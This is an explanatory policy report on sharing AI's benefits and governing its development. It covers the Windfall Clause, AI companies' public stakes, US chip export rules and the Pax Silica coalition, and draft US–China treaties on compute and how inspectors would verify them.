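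O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a promise that any AI company could sign. The company would commit, before it had a serious prospect of extremely large profits, to donate part of them for the benefit of humanity. The amount would depend on the company's annual profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Like income tax, each rate would apply only to the profit within its bracket:

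| Profit as a share of world output | Share of that profit to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

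World output is now a little over $100 trillion a year, so the clause would start to apply at annual profits of a little over $100 billion. A few technology companies already earn about that much. They would owe only 1% of profits above that threshold, a rate set deliberately low so that small early payments would test whether the clause works.

Signing the clause would probably be legal for an American company. Courts give directors wide discretion over donations and judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to share options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later earned him over $5.3 billion before tax. The options were reasonable when Facebook granted them, even though $5.3 billion would have been absurd pay for running such a small company.

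Governments could tax windfall profits instead, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better. But a company can sign the clause without waiting for a political majority, and its donations can cross borders more easily than tax revenue. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that the clause could reduce a company's payment if its taxes were already high. *Democratising AI* (2023) calls the clause a middle-ground approach, since taxes might not capture enough of a monopoly's profits.

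Companies might also find ways around it. If the company in the example split into two, each earning $2.5 trillion, neither would reach the 20% bracket. Each would owe $22.3 billion, so the total would fall from $488 billion to under $45 billion. A workable contract would have to count related companies together and stop them from hiding profits by overpaying one another for chips or services.

No major AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI's profit cap was the closest equivalent.

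### Is an unlikely payment a cheap promise?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing early should cost a company little because the windfall will probably never come. They assume a 1% chance that the company will owe $488 billion every year from 2060, and discount future payments by about 10% a year because money later is worth less than money now. On these assumptions, the expected payments were worth $649 million in 2019. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million in that one year.

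A discount rate of exactly 10% actually gives about $1.1 billion. But the comparison with Gilead makes the clause look more expensive than it is, because it compares the cost of all future payments with a single year of donations. Even $1.1 billion is less than Gilead would donate in three years at the same rate.

The cost is larger for a company whose investors are mainly paying for the chance of a windfall. In the example, the clause takes almost 10% of any windfall profits, however unlikely they are. If half of a company's market value comes from that chance, signing reduces its value by nearly 5%. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in October 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026). On these assumptions, signing would cost its owners about $68 billion.

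The expected cost of signing also rises as success gets closer. With a 10% chance of the same payments starting in 15 years, it is about $129 billion, more than 100 times the 2019 figure. Signing early is much cheaper, but a company still needs a reason to sign. It might hope for public goodwill, easier recruitment or lighter regulation.

Oil companies had a stronger reason to pool a field before drilling than AI developers have to sign the Windfall Clause. The pool paid its members, so a company whose own lease was dry still got a share. Payments under the Windfall Clause go to the public, so a company that signs gets nothing if a competitor earns the windfall. Developers might find the clause more attractive if part of each payment went to the other signatories, although competition authorities would probably object to companies sharing profits.

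### Donated computing and withdrawn access

Companies have given away some computing power, but very little compared with what they own. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 to give researchers access to computing, data and models. Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits to the pilot, and Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software. Microsoft's pledge was worth less than five hours of its capital spending that fiscal year, which was more than $40 billion. Nvidia's was worth a little over four hours of its revenue in the fiscal year that had just ended.

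Anthropic has announced larger sums in cash. In June 2026 it committed $200 million to research on economic policy and $150 million to a national fellowship programme, according to Fortune (2026). Together, these commitments equal about 0.03% of the company's value in November 2026.

Even paying customers can lose access if a competitor buys them. In August 2026 OpenAI decided to end access to its models for Cursor, an AI coding tool, after SpaceX, which also develops AI models, bought it. In 2025 Anthropic had restricted access to its models for Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI would buy it.

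The Cursor decision did not break the charter, which promised help only to a safety-conscious project close to AGI. But a company that refuses to sell to a rival's subsidiary seems unlikely to have its staff work for that rival.

### Giving the public a stake

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026 that would give every American citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. In June, senior US officials held preliminary talks with AI companies about voluntarily giving the government shares, according to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI as Trump explores* (Thubron, 2026). Altman had raised the idea with President Trump the year before. Anthropic was reportedly not involved. Mint's *Trump's AI wealth plan* puts the stakes under discussion at 1% to 5%.

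By July OpenAI was considering giving the government a 5% stake, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), though a source described the conversations as very preliminary. OpenAI wanted other developers to give a similar stake, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would. In June, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that no legal mechanism existed for such a transfer.

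At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, 5% of OpenAI is worth $70 billion, or roughly $200 for each American. Senator Bernie Sanders filed a bill in June that would go further, putting 50% of the voting shares of American AI companies into a public fund. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion and expected it to pay every American $1,000 a year.

A company worried about the Sanders bill might give the government a 5% stake to reduce the risk of losing 50%. If the gift lowered that risk by more than ten percentage points, the owners would lose less on average. Even if the bill had little chance of passing, a stake could also win goodwill from officials who can delay a new model. Axios pointed out that the government would then have a financial interest in its own decisions about releasing OpenAI's models. A regulator that owns shares may be too lenient with the company or too hard on its competitors.

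In the autumn, Anthropic and SpaceX each announced a scheme. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5% of the company's shares to a new fund in October, subject to shareholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If each 50% rise is measured from the previous step, the fund could hold 11% once the company is worth about 3.4 times the baseline. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that Anthropic had not yet disclosed the baseline. Together, the fund, the co-founders' pledge to donate 80% of their shares and a scheme to match employees' donations would direct about 20% of the company to public purposes.

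Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public. On 25 November SpaceX promised one new share to every active Trump Account, a type of investment account for American children, and Musk promised to match it from his own holding. Reuters' *Musk pledges two SpaceX shares for every American child* (2026) values the two gifts at nearly $18 billion, compared with about $54 billion for Anthropic's fund. Each child would get about $255. Musk would give up about 1% of his SpaceX shares.

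Musk's SpaceX gift leaves the company no say over how recipients use the money. Anthropic can direct its fund towards, for instance, people who lose their jobs to AI, but it keeps control of the money for longer. Its announcement does not limit the fund to Americans, whereas the SpaceX gift and the proposed government stakes would benefit only Americans. OpenAI's charter promised benefits for all of humanity. Under Bostrom's open global investment model, foreigners could at least buy shares.

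### Promises that depend on competitors

A company may make a sacrifice only if its competitors do too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by three OpenAI researchers (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), identifies five conditions that make cooperation between developers more likely. The companies trust one another, gain a lot if all cooperate and lose a lot if none do. Each also loses little if it cooperates and a competitor doesn't, and gains little if it cheats while the others cooperate.

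Hosting outside evaluators comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Hosting evaluators takes staff time and risks leaks, but a company can end their access if its competitor doesn't do the same.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that hosting evaluators costs a company 1 and that each company gets a benefit of 4 if both do it. A company that goes first breaks even if it sees a 25% chance that the other will follow. Now suppose that stopping a major training run costs 20 and that each company gets a benefit of 24 if both stop. The first company would then need to see at least an 83% chance that the other will follow. The net gain if both stop is 4 rather than 3, but a company that stops alone loses 20 rather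 than 1. The September pledges are therefore only weak evidence that the two companies would share something as valuable as their models.

Later that month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, who called it morally binding. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that they agreed to monitor their models' capabilities through internal controls, work with outside auditors and set up an independent committee. They promised to have the internal teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, and want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess compliance. Because every signatory has the same duties, a company that complies won't fall behind as long as the others do too. The accord only covers oversight, however, and doesn't require companies to give up profits, models or chips.

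OpenAI's proposed 5% stake also depended partly on what its competitors did. Giving away shares would not slow OpenAI's research, but investors might prefer a rival that had kept all its shares.

### Who could go to court?

OpenAI's charter would be hard for a rival to enforce because OpenAI had no contract with the rival and left the terms of its help to later agreements. The White House accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would risk its reputation and its relations with the government, but probably not a lawsuit for breach.

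The profit cap had more legal force, because investors had accepted it in their contracts and a charity was entitled to the excess. In the United States, state attorneys general protect charitable assets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had secured concessions in the restructuring to ensure the assets were used for their intended purpose. His involvement gave the public some protection, but people could not insist on keeping the original cap.

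A Windfall Clause would need careful drafting because American courts usually enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, with exceptions for some charitable pledges. Companies could solve this by exchanging promises with one another, and could give the body that distributes the money a right to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the details of monitoring and enforcement to later work.

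Nobody could easily force Anthropic to add the extra 2% blocks of shares, because the board has discretion. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary, so Anthropic controls the fund's shares until they are given away, unless it adopts rules that limit that control. By October it had not published any such rules. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest against profit. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue if directors neglect this duty, but in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A worker could not sue merely because they hoped for help from the fund.

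SpaceX said it would transfer its shares to the children's accounts in December 2026, and it generally could not take them back once they arrived. Musk's matching shares were not due until June 2027, when he would be free to transfer them. Until then the children would have only his promise, and courts rarely enforce a promise to make a gift.

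## Access to AI chips between countries, 2025–2026

The US government decides which countries may buy the most advanced AI chips. American companies design most of these chips, and US export controls cover them even when they are made in Taiwan. In January 2025 the government published a rule that gave most countries a quota. It withdrew the rule four months later and has since negotiated with governments one at a time, while building a coalition called Pax Silica. Its members have promised to protect AI technology together, but none has a guaranteed number of chips.

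### A quota for most of the world

The Biden administration announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion a week before it left office. Earlier controls had mainly targeted China and a few dozen other countries. The new rule created a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced chips, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, and also covered the weights of the most advanced models that companies keep private. How much a country could buy depended on its group:

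| Group | Countries | Chips allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No quota |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore and the Gulf states | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027 |
| Arms-embargoed countries | About two dozen, including China and Russia | Almost none |

A country in the middle group could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer, did not count towards the quota. Companies that passed a security review could also buy more.

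American cloud companies could build data centres in middle-group countries, but had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and its close allies combined. They could put no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. A company with a million H100s could therefore have placed up to 250,000 in the middle group, including up to 70,000 in India.

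No other government had agreed to these numbers, and the United States could change them on its own. But they were public, so a country knew how much it could buy and what it had to do to get more.

### Why Washington withdrew the rule

The Trump administration announced the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The bureau promised a replacement and told its officials not to enforce the old rule in the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion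 as Biden Exits*.

The complaint about second-tier status had some force, since the middle group included Israel, Singapore, Poland and Switzerland. But a published quota also left Washington with less to bargain over. Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* reported that the replacement might become part of the tariff negotiations. President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day his administration announced the rescission, and chips were among the things he could offer.

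### Chips for the Gulf

During that trip, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so the campus could run about 3.6 million of them. The chips allowed under the withdrawn rule's basic quota would have needed about 70 megawatts.

Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centres there. In return, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own, and to tighten its rules against passing on American technology.

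The UAE had to wait until November 2025 for the US Commerce Department to approve sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42. The department approved the same number for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. The UAE Embassy in Washington called the authorization a milestone in a trusted partnership. The approved amounts were much smaller than the figures from May, which suggests that the US government preferred to release the chips in stages and see how the Gulf states behaved.

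G42 has offered to show continuously where its American chips are and who is using them, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. Few buyers would volunteer for that, but G42 had no other supplier of comparable chips.

### China's changing terms

The United States barred sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia later designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20 too. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from these sales in exchange for licences. The Chinese government then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

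In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Under terms the Commerce Department published in January 2026, officials would review each application, an independent laboratory in the United States would test the chips, and sales of a given chip to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers.

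The ban was meant to limit China's computing power. The 25% brings in money but does nothing to achieve that. The volume limit does more to achieve it. If American customers have bought a million H200s, Chinese customers can have at most half a million.

The US terms for selling AI chips to China changed five times between April 2025 and January 2026. By November 2025, the US government was urgently reconsidering its controls again, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Sky News Arabia's *درع دولي لتقنيات المستقبل.. ما هو "إعلان سان فرانسيسكو"؟*. Trump had also ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China illegally, according to NDTV. A Chinese company can hardly plan a data centre around such unstable terms, so the Chinese government has good reason to support its own chipmakers even while their chips are worse.

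### What Pax Silica members promise

Pax Silica aims to secure everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. The UAE, Qatar and India joined early in 2026, and the EU joined in June, as the European Commission announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By August the declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

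The official text is *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025). Members intend to cooperate on screening foreign investment, enforcing their own rules to protect sensitive technology, and countering "non-market practices" such as dumping. They also "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The declaration contains no quantities, prices or dates, and no procedure for a member that thinks it has received too little access.

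NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* printed a harsher version than the Australian text, possibly an earlier draft. In it, members recognize the importance of coordinating enforcement against "countries or entities of concern" and build only networks free from such countries' control. The Australian text omits that phrase and refers to cooperation instead of coordination. If the American side wrote the harsher version, its partners got some of the wording changed but did not get a firmer promise of chips.

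In June 2026, 35 countries signed the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which is separate from Pax Silica. Bahrain, for one, signed the statement without having joined Pax Silica, although some reports have treated all 35 signatories as members. Signatories intend to "expand access to AI compute", encourage investment in data centres and explore exporting AI technology together. They also support regulation that favours innovation and growth. The statement does not commit any country to supply or pay for anything.

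The United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026 with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Five of these nine partners had been in the middle group under the withdrawn rule. According to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), members agree to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure together. Sensitive technology includes software and knowledge, and is defined as technology whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a military advantage or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy supplies and digital platforms. The declaration also provides for working groups. The State Department proposed five, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience, but none is responsible for dividing up chips.

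Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to A News.

### Does any of it bind the United States?

None of the three texts restricts American export controls. Members cooperate on enforcing their "respective policies", so the United States can tighten its own without consulting the others. Intelsat's smaller members, by contrast, had votes and a target date for renegotiating the terms.

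In the same month as the joint statement, the Commerce Department made Anthropic stop all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The National. The ban included citizens of Pax Silica countries. Asked about this, a State Department representative said that ensuring American dominance and protecting critical technology are compatible, and that the coalition is "built exactly on that understanding".

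There is little sign that joining Pax Silica brings a country chips. The UAE received its chip authorization in November 2025, before it joined. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, supports the initiative but finds few tangible results after the June summit, among them a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project to speed AI goods through Panama. He warns that Pax Silica would be undercut if partners saw no clear benefits. NDTV points out that India's membership does not end its dependence on foreign technology.

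Other countries in the group have some leverage over the United States, because its chips depend on Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory and Japanese materials. These countries could demand firmer terms if they acted together, but so far they have mostly negotiated with Washington separately. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe weakens its position by lacking a unified semiconductor policy.

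### Proposals for wider sharing

In 2024, a United Nations advisory body proposed a global AI fund and a network of centres that would train researchers and officials and give them computing power and data. The fund would pool money and donated computing power for countries that cannot afford their own. In February 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said the target for the fund was $3 billion. That would buy 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. The five American companies that spend the most on AI infrastructure and related investment were on course to spend the same amount in about a day and a half.

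Guterres was speaking at a summit in New Delhi, where India presented a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The charter encourages access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation, but it is voluntary and commits nobody to pay. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration, which took note of the charter. Those two probably endorsed it because doing so required nothing of them. India also signed the Pax Silica declaration at the summit, so it evidently saw no conflict between calling for wide access and joining a group led by the United States, which has the chips.

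In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. He complained that a few countries and companies had most of the key resources, and offered to share China's experience and products with developing countries, but did not name a budget. China can share models more easily than chips because it has released many models openly but is short of advanced chips.

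The American government has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI. Helberg argues, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026), that the UN's emphasis on "digital sovereignty" would lead countries to invest in duplicate systems. He is right that duplication costs money, but a country that saves this money by relying on one foreign supplier has no alternative if the supplier cuts it off.

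China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by calling AI the common wealth of humanity and rejecting closed blocs, according to Sky News Arabia. China can easily take this position because the bloc excludes it.

### Why a holder might share

Countries that control AI chips have partly commercial reasons to share them. If the United States refuses to sell to a country, that country may buy Chinese equipment and keep buying it because its engineers and software will have adapted to it. The Carnegie Endowment says Pax Silica appears to be a front end for promoting American technology. Sharing can also win allies, which matters because allies supply parts of the chips.

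A more ambitious aim is to get other countries to accept safety rules. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a group of states led by the United States and its democratic allies, whose members would make three commitments:

- They would regulate their most advanced AI systems to prevent catastrophes.
- Those that gained most from AI would share benefits with other members, especially poorer ones.
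- They would coordinate export controls and security so that outsiders could not undercut the rules.

Safety rules, shared benefits and export controls support one another. Shared benefits compensate countries for the burden of following the safety rules, and export controls stop countries from gaining by staying outside and ignoring them. Members would write the standards into their own laws, and outside inspectors and other members would check compliance. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership and its access to advanced chips and models.

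An expelled country would keep the chips it already had, but they would soon matter less. If the world's computing power kept tripling each year, as it roughly did in 2025, a country with 3% of the total would have 1% a year later unless it found another supplier. Model weights are different, because the expelled country could go on using them and buy chips elsewhere. O'Keefe therefore wants benefits that strengthen the recipient without undermining the agreement if the recipient defects.

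The Pax Silica coalition has export controls and some language about sharing, but its position on regulation is almost the opposite of requiring common safety rules. According to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*, an American official promised to resist other countries' "burdensome regulations". The United States is using access to chips to spread its technology and its preference for light regulation, so the coalition is not yet evidence that countries will follow safety rules in exchange for chips.

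### Sharing benefits or sharing power

In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen distinguishes two kinds of offer, benefit-sharing and power-sharing. Benefit-sharing gives the recipient something useful, such as money, medical technology or monitored access to a model, without much changing the balance of power. Power-sharing changes that balance, for example when the leading state hands over model weights or lets another state veto the release of a new system. He admits that the line is blurry, since a large enough irrevocable payment would also shift power.

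A holder can limit its offer by sharing a model that is one to three generations old, restricting it to one field such as healthcare, slowing it down or filtering its answers. It can also provide computing power that may be used only to run existing models, not to train new ones. Judged by these limits, American companies' data centres in Abu Dhabi are closer to benefit-sharing, while chips sold to G42 for its own use are closer to power-sharing. Seats on Pax Silica's working groups are a benefit, because they carry no right to make decisions about American chips.

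Benefits may be enough to persuade a country to adopt safety rules, but probably not to give up an AI programme it considers vital. In an invented example, a country's programme is worth 30 to it, and the United States offers access worth 50 if the country dismantles the programme. If the United States later cuts off access, the country is left with 5. It should accept only if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is below 44% (20 ÷ 45). If it only pauses the programme, and could restart it and recover a value of 20, it can accept a risk of up to 67% (20 ÷ 30). This is why Justen suggests agreements in small, reversible steps. He also suggests treaties with fixed penalties, and deposits that a party loses if it breaks its promise.

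Such measures may fail if one state gains a decisive lead in AI, because it might become so rich and secure that no penalty could hurt it. Other countries that foresee this may refuse a deal even if the leader means to keep it. Sharing power early would help, because the recipient would have something the leader could not take back. But it would also reduce the lead, which Justen wants to use partly to buy time for safety work.

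A generous US offer to pay countries to slow their AI programmes could also backfire by giving countries without a programme a reason to start one. A similar incentive led oil companies in East Texas to drill extra wells.

### Is conditional access coercion?

Critics of Pax Silica see it as a way to keep other countries dependent. In *Pax Silica a vehicle for vassalage*, a British opinion piece, Howell (2026) objects that the UK joined, as far as he can tell, without any debate in Parliament. He also mentions that the US might have sovereignty over a planned technology zone in the Philippines, its former colony. The Carnegie Endowment is friendlier to the project but also urges American diplomats to avoid coercion. It noted in March 2026 that Pax Silica had no licensing requirements.

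A conditional offer is not coercive if a country can refuse it and be no worse off than before, however badly it wants what is offered. The American offer is harder to defend on this test, because Washington has also made the main alternative, Huawei's AI chips, riskier. On the day it withdrew the quota rule, the Commerce Department warned companies that using those chips could break American export rules, even outside the United States. Existing customers are also more vulnerable to pressure than new ones, because they may already depend on American models.

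O'Keefe's proposal largely answers this objection. Membership would be open to most states willing to follow the rules. Recipients would take the lead in deciding which benefits to ask for and would help shape the agreement from the start. He also expects allies to want procedures that restrain the more powerful members. Some conditions would remain, but they would serve more than the leader's own advantage, because a dangerous system built in one country could harm all the others. Without them, a country could take the benefits and ignore the safety rules.

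This is a good defence of *Chips for Peace* but a weak one of Pax Silica, in which the United States decides who gets its chips and has accepted no procedure that restrains it. Members can leave this non-binding coalition whenever they like, which gives them some protection, but leaving would not get them any chips.

O'Keefe leaves open whether countries that are not democracies could join his group. China is the difficult case because it is trying to build a chip industry that does not depend on the United States or its allies. If it succeeds, countries expelled from the group could buy chips from China instead.

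## Proposed US–China agreements on compute, and how they would be enforced

A limit on AI development in the United States and China would need both governments' consent, and neither would take the other's word that it was complying. No such agreement exists, but there are two detailed drafts. Both rely on inspectors to count chips and check what they are used for. Inspectors could start counting now, but engineers have yet to build much of the equipment needed to check how chips are used, and a determined government might still hide a medium-sized data centre.

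Official talks are far from an agreement on compute. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Reuters reported. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits anyone's compute.

### Two draft agreements

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until somebody knows how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the institute's draft treaty, which could halt the development of stronger general-purpose models for decades but would let people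 keep using existing ones.

The treaty measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic operations a chip performs. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ or so used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list.

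The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a proposal called Plan A in July 2026. It would slow research, make AI companies more open and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's *AI 2040*, which announced the plan, describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan is a story in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence arrives in the story in 2030.

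| | Institute's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A council of the United States and China, by consensus | Each country regulates its own companies, and the others check |
| What each side declares | Every cluster of more than 16 H100s | Its compute, with a target of about 99% of the world total |
| What inspectors examine | Chip factories, data centres and medium-sized training runs | Chip numbers, data centres and training runs |
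| What follows a breach | Diplomacy and sanctions, then disruption of the project | Destruction of compute built since the deal |

In the institute's draft, a technical body does the daily work and either country can veto its decisions. If the two countries disagree about a change, the existing limits stay in force, which suits a treaty meant to stop development. Plan A is vaguer about how decisions would be made. A critical review, also titled *AI 2040*, objects that the plan explains how governments would see all the computing but gives them no procedure for making decisions. This gap is serious because the two governments would have to agree in 2035 that a model had reached the level of the best experts, and in 2040 that it was safe to continue.

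### Counting the chips

Governments can control compute more easily than data or ideas. Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that large data centres are hard to hide, chips are easy to count, suppliers can refuse to sell them, and very few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, build on the last point. Besides TSMC, they name the three companies that make high-speed memory for AI chips and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

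Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. The institute's draft would stop production at any factory that inspectors could not track.

Chips already in use are harder to deal with. Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), bring it into a declared site and submit a register. It would then update the register every 90 days. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that physical inspection could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removed any. Chips could instead report their own location, which would reduce the need for visits but require more technology.

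None of this detects chips that a country has not declared. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, but that would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

Satellites can find big data centres by their cooling equipment. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s, and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. These limits come from public research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

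Enforcing the institute's draft would require much finer detection than that. By its own figures, 16 H100s would take two years to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run, so a hidden site with 1,000 would take about 12 days. Satellites would probably miss a site that small, so enforcement would have to rely on sales records, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.

Better algorithms make the problem worse every year, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three a year. If that continued, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 11,000 in two years and fewer than 4,000 in three. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, although Scher and colleagues dislike having to restrict it.

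### Checking what the chips run

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to determine whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Training requires chips to exchange far more data with one another, so slow cables between them would prevent most large training runs while still allowing ordinary use. Sensors could also record how much power the chips draw.

To learn more, inspectors could use network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips. The operator would declare what each chip was doing and commit to a record of it. Inspectors would then rerun a randomly chosen sample of the recorded work on their own equipment, and if the results differed, they would know the declaration was false.

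Random sampling makes this practical because inspectors don't have to check every record. If an operator falsifies 1% of its records and inspectors check 300 at random, there is about a 5% chance that they miss every false one (0.99³⁰⁰).

A data centre may also hold military secrets or customers' private data, so *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes analysing the records in rooms with no outside connection. Each country could rely on its own chips for the most sensitive steps, so the two would not have to trust the same ones.

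If inspectors still could not tell what a data centre was doing, the institute's draft would require the owner to shut it down. Koopmanschap and Barten regard shutdown as the reliable last resort. It is also expensive, so companies would have good reason to help develop something better.

### What exists today

Satellites, cameras, power meters and human inspectors are available now, and nuclear inspectors already use cameras and seals on a large scale. Many AI chips also have some of the security functions that on-chip checks would need. But nobody has combined these into a system that the United States and China could both rely on.

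Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that chip-level controls strong enough to resist a government would take another two to five years to develop. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes tools that could check whether a company was running an approved model or training on agreed data. Amodo is still building these tools and wants governments to say which checks matter most. The Washington think tank IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data centre.

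Plan A appears to be far from its target of 99% coverage. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment found many essential systems missing and core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring late or not started. Money is probably not the main obstacle, since the plan's supporters expect the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion and the checks to add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

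### Responding to a breach

Under the institute's draft, enforcement would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, countries could take stronger action to disrupt the project. Keeping chips in a few known places would make them easier for other countries to disable.

It is less clear what would happen if the United States or China cheated. The council must approve surprise inspections by consensus, so under that rule alone, a suspected country could block an inspection of itself, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed punishment under the UN Charter in 1946. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country gather its own intelligence without a vote.

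Plan A tries to make the deal reversible. Suppose each country has 100 units of compute when it signs, and both build up to 300. If the deal collapses, both lose the 200 units they added under it, so neither can use them to win an AI race. To make this possible, each country could have a kill switch for the other's new chips. Alternatively, each could build its new data centres abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory.

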